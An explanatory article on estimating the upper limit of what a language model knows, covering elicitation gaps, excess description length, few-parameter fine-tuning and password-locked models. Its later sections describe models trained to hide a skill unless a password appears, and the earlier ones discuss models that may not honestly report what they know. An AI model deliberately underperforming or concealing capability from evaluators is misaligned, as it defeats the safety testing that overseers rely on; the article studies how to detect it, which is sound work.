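# Estimating the upper limit of what an AI model knows about a task

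## What it means for a model to know a task, and why tests give lower bounds

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the program on text. What the model has learned about organic chemistry or French vocabulary is stored in those weights in a form that nobody can read directly, so researchers estimate it, mostly by giving the model a task and scoring the result. These scores are often too low, because a model can fail at a task even when its weights contain enough information to do it. Estimating the upper limit of a model's knowledge means working out how much higher the score could have been. Developers and governments rely on these estimates when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and researchers rely on them when reporting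 that a training method recovers most of what a model can do.

The same model can miss a question under one prompt and answer it under another. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They asked bare questions about each fact, and also asked one of those questions after the article passage leading up to the fact, cut off before the answer. With the passage, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced 95–98% of the facts. With only the bare questions and no reasoning before answering, they failed on 26–34%.

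Part of that gap comes from how the model was scored. A fact was counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests that supplied the article, but as known only if it passed all four questions asked without the article. Two of those four reversed the fact, asking who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs. Even so, the higher estimate of what such a model knows, about 97% of the facts rather than about 70%, is closer to what the weights hold, and the experiment doesn't rule out that another prompt would raise it further.

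### How models acquire knowledge and how testers look for it

Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it, changing its weights through further training on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones.

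Prompting changes only the text the model receives, not its weights. A prompt can include instructions, worked examples or a request to reason step by step. Testers can also add software, called scaffolding, that lets the model use tools and feeds the results back to it.

A model outputs probabilities for the next word, and software samples from them, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Testers sometimes draw many answers and check whether any is correct. They can also use a scoring rule to choose which answer to submit.

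As a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from these activations rather than from the model's answer. A probe can pick up information that never reaches the model's output.

### Exhibiting a skill and possessing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional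 translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because a model with no French could then pass by looking words up. The paper calls a capability hidden from a developer or auditor if a suitable prompt exists but they do not know it. It also creates such cases deliberately with password-locked models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password.

Philosophers and linguists have long made a similar distinction between competence and performance. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the example of a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get one wrong in a badly lit room without having lost the skill. They think most machine learning researchers already use a similar definition, in which a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. For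 a language model, these conditions include the prompt, the sampling method and any surrounding software.

Latent knowledge is what a model's weights hold about a task, whether or not its ordinary answers show it. Elicitation is any procedure meant to make a model show knowledge or skill it already has. A ceiling is the score that a study treats as the model's maximum, though its true maximum may be different.

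"Latent" also has an older and narrower use in AI safety, where it describes knowledge hidden from the people asking, who cannot observe the fact and so cannot mark the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, stated it formally as the problem of designing a training strategy that produces a capable system which honestly reports its beliefs. For example, suppose a model is trained to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model could fit the training data perfectly either by reporting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. The two methods give different answers only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback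 on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honest reporting, provided the evaluator would err somewhere outside the training situations and the training does not favour one capable system over another. A fine-tuned model could therefore score perfectly on every question people can check and still not report what it knows on other questions.

The harder disagreement is over which procedures are acceptable. Greenblatt and colleagues allow only prompts. They note that their definition covers what someone could exploit through a developer's online interface, but leaves out skills that a little fine-tuning would bring out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's activations as it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as strictly a new model, but accept that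 a skill produced by very little training is indirect evidence that the original already had it. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) is far more permissive, and informally counts any answer that an algorithm could compute from the model's probabilities as implicit knowledge. Taken literally, that sets no limit on how much of the work the algorithm does, so the algorithm could supply the answer itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) instead asks what behaviour training can make attainable from a given model under stated limits on information and optimization, which can be answered without settling what the model knew beforehand. A model can possess a skill under one of these definitions and lack it under another, so a figure for what a model "knows" is hard to interpret unless its author says which procedures were allowed.

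### Why a success proves more than a failure

Let A be the fixed set of acceptable procedures, and let K be the best score the model gets under any of them. K measures how much the model knows about the task. An evaluator has time to try only some of the procedures in A, and reports the best score among those, B.

Every procedure the evaluator tried belongs to A, so B cannot be higher than K. A single score of 70% therefore establishes that K is at least 70%. But if everything the evaluator tried scored 5%, K might be 5% or 95%, because it also depends on procedures that nobody ran. To treat B as an upper bound, the evaluator has to assume something like "no untried acceptable procedure would beat B by more than a few points", which the test scores alone do not establish. The evaluator cannot observe the size of the difference between K and B, which is called the elicitation gap.

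Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make the same argument about safety testing, and add that there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has elicited a capability as well as possible. In their main example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in a benchmark of software vulnerabilities called CyberSecEval 2. A later project gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The first result had underestimated what the model could do by a factor of at least fourteen. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn previously latent capabilities out of models many times, sometimes long after release.

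The lower bound holds only for the tasks the evaluator set. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a standardized set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but its performance on real systems could be quite different.

A failed search should lower an evaluator's estimate of K if the same methods have reliably uncovered skills in cases where the skill was known to be present. How much it should lower the estimate depends on how closely the new model resembles those cases, and the practical record here is discouraging. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and finds that current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly across models and tasks.

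The added premise is easy to miss when it is built into a definition. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that upper-bounds what a model might achieve in deployment, then spends most of its length on the assumptions needed to make that true, such as that training actually penalizes underperformance. Harding and Sharadin's testing protocol has a similar problem. Their definition of ability covers all background conditions, but their protocol calls for trying "several" and concluding that the model lacks the ability if none of them works. A positive verdict follows from their definition, but a negative one also requires that the conditions tried included a good one.

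### How a score can overstate what a model knew

All of this assumes that a success is genuine, and there are a number of ways for it not to be.

A procedure meant to elicit a skill may instead have taught it. This is easy to see when the prompt includes a dictionary, but harder to judge with fine-tuning, because training that uncovers an existing skill and training that instils a new one can lead to the same score. Greenblatt and colleagues note that in earlier experiments where fine-tuning undid a model's safety training, it is not always clear whether the fine-tuning elicited hidden capabilities or retaught them. One proposed way to distinguish the two is excess description length, which measures in bits how much generalizable information a model took from its training data.

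Luck is another source of error, and its effect grows with the number of attempts. On a question with four options, a program that guesses at random has a 25% chance of being right on one try, and about a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every word at random. It has some chance of producing any text, but hardly anyone would credit it with abilities for that reason. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with luck by counting a task as a stable capability only if the model's probability of success clears a set minimum. The estimated upper limit therefore depends on the minimum chosen.

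A model may also have seen the test. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Kıcıman and colleagues, who were evaluating GPT-4's causal reasoning and found that it had largely memorized a standard dataset of cause-and-effect pairs. A model may instead reach right answers by a shortcut. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but McCoy and colleagues traced much of the score to crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. When they wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's score fell.

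Harding and Sharadin propose counting a success only when the best explanation for the output is that the model did the task in question. They imagine a prompt that contains an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, followed by a request for 23 + 34. The model prints 57, which is correct but is no evidence that it can add. Their check is to change the input in two ways. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model that is following the instruction to print 57 fails the check because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. They concede that no behavioural test can separate two abilities that produce the same outputs for every input, and that for some tasks, such as translation, it is hard to find a change to the input that should make no difference.

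Probes have their own version of the French dictionary problem, because a probe is a trained classifier and may learn the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which can memorize that "walk" is labelled "verb" without using anything the language model has computed about the word's role in the sentence. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the probe on those labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, its high accuracy is very weak evidence of what the model knows. Some researchers therefore prefer simple probes, which can memorize less. Others object that a more powerful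 probe can give a better estimate if the aim is to measure how much information the activations carry. A simpler probe is less likely to supply the knowledge itself but more likely to miss what the model knows.

### Knowing a fact, recognizing an answer, doing a task

"Knowing" can mean several things, and a ceiling for one need not hold for the others. Calderon and colleagues show a difference between producing an answer and picking it from a list. When models had to produce an answer, nearly all did worse on questions that reversed a fact; GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the models could pick from four options, reverse questions were easier than the original ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two directions necessarily have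 different wrong options, but the pattern is consistent enough to suggest that the models had stored the link between the two names and could not always retrieve it when starting from one of them.

A model that can't recall an answer directly can sometimes still find it by generating many candidates and recognizing the best one. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* describes something similar in models that reason at length before answering. They explore several possibilities and pick one that looks promising, which they may not have thought of at the start. This works only if the model generates a good candidate.

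Carrying out a task takes more than knowing facts. Exploiting a buffer overflow, for example, requires facts about memory, but also a sequence of steps, with errors to notice and correct along the way. GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% without any change to its weights, so the weights held enough for the task once the scaffolding was there, though it is arguable how much of the skill belonged to the scaffolding. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may be partly competent at each component of a dangerous task and learn the rest from material it reads while working. The distinction between knowing something and being given it is reasonably clear for a fact about Oasis but less clear for a long task, and the very high storage rates that Calderon and colleagues found for single Wikipedia facts don't help to draw it there.

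### An attempt at a bound from above

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) tries to derive mathematically an upper bound on what a system knows about a task, which ordinary testing does not provide. It considers a fixed list of situations, in each of which the system chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as ten multiple-choice questions with four options each. A policy gives the probability of each action in every situation. With a given budget of computing time or text, the system can carry out only some policies. C is the set of those policies and all mixtures of them.

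Elicitation gives the inner bound on C. Every policy that an evaluator gets the system to carry out is a point in C, and so is every mixture of those points. A handful of elicited policies therefore marks out a region that C must contain, which is the lower-bound argument in geometric form.

The evaluator finds the outer bound using probe tasks, which are unrelated to the classifiers described above. Each probe task assigns a penalty to every action in every situation, and the evaluator finds the lowest average penalty the system can reach. No policy in C can do better than that minimum, so all of C lies on one side of a flat boundary. Boundaries from enough directions enclose C in an outer region. If the outer and inner regions are nowhere more than a distance δ apart, the evaluator can predict the system's best result on any new task over the same situations with an error of at most L√a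 × δ, where L is the largest possible penalty and a is the number of actions.

The guarantee assumes that the list of situations is finite and declared in advance, that the budget and the way of running the system stay fixed, that penalties are bounded, and that the evaluator measures each one on fresh, independent draws. These assumptions are ordinary enough. The remaining assumption is that on every probe task the evaluator has already found a policy within a known small margin of the best one the system can carry out. The lower-bound argument lacks this premise. If the system underperforms on a probe by more than the margin, because of a poor prompt or for any other reason, the boundary can cut through C, and the supposed outer bound then excludes things the system can do. Liu's proof assumes the margin and provides no way to certify it.

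The number of probes needed is also very large. Suppose the evaluator wants to know the best achievable error rate to within 20 percentage points on every possible task over the ten four-option questions, with penalties between 0 and 1. Liu's formula guarantees that about 10^70 probes are enough. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer might be enough. But Liu also derives a minimum for any deterministic method of this type, and in this example, once the tolerated error is small, halving it multiplies the minimum by about 23,000.

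Estimating what a model knows is harder when its use is open-ended. Liu considers the simplest possible system, with two actions and a single policy, and asks how well a given number of exact probes can reconstruct it. If the evaluator probes the most common situations, the worst-case error is half the total probability of the remaining ones. If the probes cover situations that make up 90% of use, the error can still be 5 percentage points. If use is spread so evenly that no single situation has any appreciable probability, no finite number of probes reduces the worst-case error. Requests typed to a chatbot are countable in principle, but few recur word for word, so an evaluator who assumed nothing about how requests resemble one another would be close to this last case.

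## Measuring whether training uncovers a skill or teaches it

Suppose a model's score on a set of chemistry questions rises from 40% to 70% after fine-tuning. The 70% is evidence of the original model's knowledge only if the training added little chemistry, so researchers have looked for ways to measure how much it added.

### Counting the bits a model takes from its training data

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines one such measure, excess description length (EDL). It starts from the model's loss on a single example, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits, and a model that gives it a probability of 1 has a loss of 0.

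A model's loss on an answer is also the number of bits needed to send that answer using the model's predictions. Donoway and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way and move on to the second. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the total length of the messages is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trained on that example.

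This sum overstates what the model learned, because part of it is uncertainty that the training never removed. If the final model still has an average loss of 0.5 bits on new examples, then about 0.5 bits of each message went on things it did not learn to predict. EDL therefore subtracts the final test loss once for each of the n training examples:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on examples it was not trained on. The model may train on the data several times, but the sum includes only losses from the first pass.

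A model might train on four examples, with losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 bits and a final test loss of 0.5. The losses add up to 4.1 bits, and subtracting 4 × 0.5 leaves an EDL of 2.1 bits. Another model might train on 100 examples, with losses falling in a straight line from 2.0 to 0.5 and the same final test loss. Its average training loss is 1.25 bits, so the losses add up to 125 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.5 leaves an EDL of 75 bits.

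Both models started at 2.0 and finished at 0.5, so a before-and-after comparison would not distinguish them, but the second took in about 36 times as much information. This suggests that the first model could already do the task and only had to learn what the examples required, while the second had to learn the skill itself.

But both sets of losses could come from the same model. EDL depends on the training algorithm, and a run with a much lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) improves more slowly and accumulates more loss before reaching the same result. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as meaningful, because some procedures extract information less efficiently, and they advise holding the algorithm fixed in any comparison. Even so, the 75 bits may result from a badly chosen learning rate rather than a missing skill.

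A low EDL can also mislead, because it points to existing knowledge only when it comes with a large improvement. If the experimenter had stopped the slower run after ten examples, the loss would have fallen only from 2.0 to about 1.86, and the EDL would have been about 0.7 bits. That is less than the first model's 2.1 bits, but only because the slower model would have learned very little.

An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could achieve, which is usually unknown. EDL instead uses the loss that training actually reached, so anyone with the training logs can compute it. But it describes only that training run and puts no limit on what a better run might have achieved.

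### How EDL behaves in simple cases

One of Donoway and colleagues' toy models has random labels. With four equally likely labels, a sensible model has a loss of 2 bits on every example, before and after training. Over 100 examples the losses add up to 200 bits, the subtraction removes 200, and EDL is zero. The model may memorize every training label, but this doesn't help it with new examples. Experimenters can use this result to check their measurement by shuffling the labels. If EDL stays well above zero, something is wrong with the measurement.

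In another toy model, a learner chooses between a fixed set of rules. Suppose there are eight equally plausible rules, and each gives a different answer to a certain question. The correct answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode and identifies the right rule, so the learner makes no mistakes afterwards. This is how the paper models elicitation. A pretrained model asked for 2 + 2 might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example can show it which kind of reply is correct.

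The paper also argues that even a yes/no label can carry many bits about the rule. A single unlikely label can, but the average is at most one bit. If seven of the eight rules predict "no" and one predicts "yes", then a "yes" provides 3 bits and identifies the rule, but it occurs only one time in eight.

A more practical problem is that a newly taught skill that matters only on rare inputs can look like elicitation, unless the experimenter scores those inputs separately. If a model learns a rule that saves 3 bits on 1% of inputs, the average saving is 0.03 bits per example. Over 1,000 examples, the rule can add at most about 30 bits to EDL, even if it was completely new to the model. A rule that saved 3 bits on every input could add up to 3,000.

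EDL also changes with the size of the training set, and the toy models predict a visible difference between eliciting a skill and teaching it. Suppose a task has 100 concepts, and an example of each takes 2 extra bits to encode until the model has seen that concept. With ten training examples, most of the test still involves unfamiliar concepts, and by the paper's formula EDL is about 0.09 bits per example. It peaks at about 0.6 with 179 examples, when the model has seen most of the concepts, then falls to 0.2 by 1,000 as further examples become redundant. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to rise at first like this when the model is learning a skill, and to fall from the start when it already has the skill.

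Answer format can make this pattern harder to see. A model that has to write "The answer is X" learns the phrase within a few examples, so its early learning is fast whether or not it can work out X. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer or teaching the format first.

They also prove that EDL is never negative on average if the training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution and no training step is expected to increase the loss on that distribution. The second condition fails if the learning rate is too high or if training continues after the model starts to overfit. A negative average then means that training made the model worse. Individual runs can also fall slightly below zero by chance. This noise is largest relative to the total when there are few examples, so a measurement like the 2.1 bits above would need to be repeated with other samples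 before anyone relied on it.

### Testing the measure on real models

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, applies EDL to language models doing arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that reaching a similar score takes orders of magnitude less information when training elicits a skill than when it teaches one. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large share of the model's best performance.

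Donoway and colleagues outline the design of a companion study that is almost certainly this one. It used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. In the most important experiment, the researchers first taught the model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then measured how much information it needed for a related task that would otherwise have required teaching. The amount fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and EDL per example now declined with more data, as it does in elicitation. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

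This is good evidence that prior knowledge lowers EDL, because the experimenters put the knowledge there themselves. Someone studying an ordinary model has to infer prior knowledge from a low EDL, and that inference also depends on how often a model can learn something unfamiliar from very few bits. Multiplication is hard to learn from scratch, so the experiment provides less evidence about easier skills.

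The companion study also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller number of added ones. LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning once the added weights had to absorb too much information. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. A simple storage limit should be the same for both, and Donoway and colleagues leave the explanation open.

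### Training only a few parameters

Another way to measure how much training could have added is to count the parameters it changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) describes experiments that trained small sets of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands, a tiny fraction of the billions in a typical model. The result held across model families, sizes and task formats, and for reasoning models.

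An S-shaped logistic curve fits the share of the gap recovered as the number of trained parameters grows. For illustration, a curve that reaches 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, with parameters on a logarithmic scale, would pass through about 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. Past the halfway point, each further tenfold increase adds less. The curve levels off near 100% because the researchers defined 100% as the score after full fine-tuning, so the levelling off doesn't show that the model has reached the limit of its ability.

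*Sparsity May Be All You Need* suggests that the parameters don't have to be chosen carefully for this to work. Training a small random selection of them was competitive with LoRA at a similar number of trained parameters.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method they call TinyLoRA. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, ordinary LoRA trains at least 3 million numbers. TinyLoRA changes a weight matrix W to

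W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W itself, and the P's are random matrices fixed in advance. Training sets only the v's, which many layers can share, so the total can be as low as one number.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems. They report that its accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters reached only 83%, and it generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

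The 15-point gain on GSM8K is doubtful. One of the paper's tables lists the untrained model at 88.2%, a baseline taken from another study, which would leave a gain of less than four points. The results on harder material are stronger evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%.

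Morris and colleagues suggest that RL does better than training on worked solutions when updates are small because its signal is cleaner. Each attempt either earns a reward or doesn't, and anything unrelated to the reward averages out over many attempts. A worked solution gives the model far more to absorb, including incidental wording, without marking which parts matter, so a tiny update fills up with details that don't help.

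So a skill can seem to need a lot of training because the training method was inefficient. An experimenter who tried only supervised fine-tuning would have needed a much larger update to reach the same accuracy, and might have concluded that the model was learning something new.

### A thousand examples, and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Work on reasoning models has since added support for the idea. Morris and colleagues cite two results from 2025. Ye and colleagues found that about a thousand examples were enough for supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, and Wang and colleagues found that a model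 could, under certain settings, learn from a single example through RL.

A thousand examples may hold a lot of information. If each worked solution ran to 1,000 words, and the model needed half a bit on average to predict each word, the set would contain 500,000 bits. Much of that would be incidental wording, but there would still be plenty of room for new methods. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how much a model learned, and EDL can't be calculated from it. The number of trained parameters is a poor guide too. Morris and colleagues trained only 13, but their GSM8K runs went through all 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts per problem each time, for a total of 90,000 rewards.

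*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. It then restates the hypothesis more precisely, as the claim that this program can be much shorter when it has access to a pretrained model. The researchers estimated these lengths for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, and found that programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to perform well.

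The estimates also varied with the stage of training. After pretraining alone, strong performance was possible but often required a program of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, the further training developers do before release, a program of less than a kilobyte was enough. A program of several megabytes can hold a lot of new information, so it would be an overstatement to say that these models could already do the task after pretraining.

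This affects how to read the 13-parameter result, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training. Training 196 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a mathematics model without the "Instruct" label, recovered only about 29% of the gap to full fine-tuning, compared with 87% for the Instruct model. This is a single comparison, and the models differ in other ways, but it is consistent with post-training having made the Instruct model easier to improve with small updates. Small updates to a released model therefore show what the model can do after all of its training, not that it learned the skill in pretraining.

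### Does "little training sufficed" mean the skill was already there?

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each come to 208 bits, and choosing the best of seven learning rates, as Morris and colleagues did, adds fewer than 3 more. The 90,000 attempts can't have added more information than that to the model. It is about as much as the 25 characters of "Work it out step by step." take up on a computer. An update that small can't store the answers to thousands of problems or a course in algebra, so nearly everything the model uses to solve the problems must come from its original weights. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards writing longer answers.

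New facts, by contrast, seem to take a lot of data to teach. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, writes that models are highly data-inefficient at learning new knowledge from small, specialized collections of text after pretraining. If that is generally true, a large improvement from very little data is more likely to be elicitation.

Random changes to the weights give further support. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola added random noise to a model's weights many times, kept the versions that did best on a task and had them vote on the answers. For large models this was competitive with standard RL methods, but in small models useful variations were extremely rare. The noise contains no information about the task, so the method adds information only by choosing which versions to keep, and choosing 20 out of 300 amounts to about 100 bits.

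A later replication had weaker results. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a search that tried 300 random changes at several noise levels, kept the best 20 and tested them on new questions. On GSM8K, 12 of 18 models had selected versions that still beat the original, but on average only a fifth of the selected versions did. Many of the others had probably scored well in the first round by luck.

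The inference can fail because some new skills are easy to learn. Suppose someone invents a convention in which the correct reply to any question about rivers is "blue" and the correct reply to anything else is "red". No model could have known this beforehand, but one that understands what a river is would learn it from a few examples, with a low EDL. A low EDL shows that the target behaviour was close to things the model could already do, though it may still be a new combination of them.

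*Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation via fine-tuning* argues that when a training set is so small that many behaviours fit it equally well, the model will learn the intended one only if it is in some sense the simplest. What is simple for a model depends on its earlier training, so success from a tiny dataset does show that earlier training supplied much of what the model needed, but a model would also learn the river convention from a tiny dataset.

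A small amount of information can also supply a missing answer. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its response to each problem by asking a stronger model ten yes/no questions. Across eight benchmarks, this recovered 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models. Ten bits can pick one candidate out of 1,024, which is more than enough to give away the answer to a multiple-choice question. However, the small model received ten new bits for each problem, or 10,000 bits over 1,000 problems, while the TinyLoRA update used the same 208 bits for every problem. A small update is convincing evidence that training uncovered a skill only if the test is large and varied compared with the information the update could hold.

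Test contamination is another explanation. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to perform equally well. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, though they also mention differences in architecture. If Qwen had seen them, the update may have brought out remembered solutions. Those are a form of latent knowledge, but they are weak evidence of whether the model can reason through unfamiliar problems.

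The inference is much safer when separate evidence shows that the knowledge was there before training. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* used probes to investigate why language models miscount. The researchers found that six models had computed the correct count and carried it to their final layer, but the part of the model that turns activations into words could not decode it. They adjusted that part, changing about 0.001% of the model's parameters, and restored single-digit counting accuracy by up to 80%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, that would be about 70,000 parameters, thousands of times more than TinyLoRA used. The result is still stronger evidence of prior knowledge than TinyLoRA's, because the researchers had found the count inside the model before they changed anything.

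### Full fine-tuning as the reference point

Many of these results are percentages of the gap between a model's score before fine-tuning and its score after full fine-tuning, so they depend on the fully fine-tuned score. Suppose a model scores 40% before fine-tuning and 60% after full fine-tuning, but already has the skill to score 80%. A small update that raises its score to 50% closes half of the measured gap but only a quarter of the gap between 40% and 80%.

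The reference score can change. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that fine-tuning on correct labels kept improving as the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Methods that had recovered nearly all of the gap with the smaller set no longer did so with the larger one, because the reference score had risen faster than theirs. In Morris and colleagues' results, small updates occasionally beat full fine-tuning, which could not happen if full fine-tuning gave the true maximum. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.0% with 392 trained parameters and 62.5% with all 7.6 billion, though the difference is small and the full fine-tuning score came from another study.

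The reference can also be too high. Full fine-tuning changes billions of parameters, so it can teach the model a lot. If ten of the twenty points between 40% and 60% came from new knowledge, an update that reached 50% would have brought out everything the original model knew, but the researchers would report that it had recovered only half. A fully fine-tuned score is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound on prior knowledge.

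An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by limiting the size of the update in advance and reporting the score itself. For example, the statement "With an update of 208 bits, this model averages 50.1% on six benchmarks" is true regardless of what full fine-tuning would have achieved. The score is a lower bound on what updates of that size can bring out, and readers can judge how much training could have taught the model in 208 bits.

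## Experiments in which the hidden skill is known in advance

A researcher who fine-tunes an ordinary model and gets a score of 60% doesn't know the highest score the model could have reached. Some researchers avoid this problem by hiding a skill in a model themselves. They train the model to perform well only under a condition they choose, record its score under that condition, and then test whether an elicitation method can reach the same score when the condition is absent.

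### Building a password-locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models for this purpose. They collected answers from a strong model and a much weaker one, then fine-tuned the strong model to give the strong answers when the prompt contained a password and the weak answers otherwise. The usual password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" After training, the model answers about as well as the original strong model with the password and about as badly as the weak one without it.

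For programming problems, the strong answers came from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and the weak ones from Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion. The researchers first trained Pythia to imitate the strong model, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the task.

They then tried to restore the hidden skill without using the password. They used different problems for locking the model, for eliciting the skill and for the final test, so the demonstrations could not give away the test answers. Later studies often report the result as a share of the known gap:

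share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 40 of the 50 missing points, or 80%.

The password score is a better reference than a fully fine-tuned score because it doesn't depend on the method under test. It still isn't a true maximum, because the weights may hold more than the password brings out. A method that falls short of the password score has certainly missed something, and one that matches it may have too. Shares slightly above 100%, which appear in some of the results below, may be noise, or the method may have brought out more than the password does.

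### How many demonstrations it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks. They used 3,837 programming problems that GPT-4 could solve, 12,500 competition mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code for the model to critique, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. They then fine-tuned the locked models on high-quality demonstrations, such as GPT-4's solutions.

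On code and mathematics, this brought the models close to their password scores. A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Excess description length is meant to detect elicitation by this sign, a large improvement from very little information, and here the experimenters already knew that the models had the skill.

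Recovering the hidden skill on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer is less informative than a full solution and easier to memorize. The correct letter out of four equally likely options provides only 2 bits, while each line of a full solution shows what kind of answer is wanted. An evaluator who stopped after ten MMLU demonstrations could easily have concluded that the model didn't know the material.

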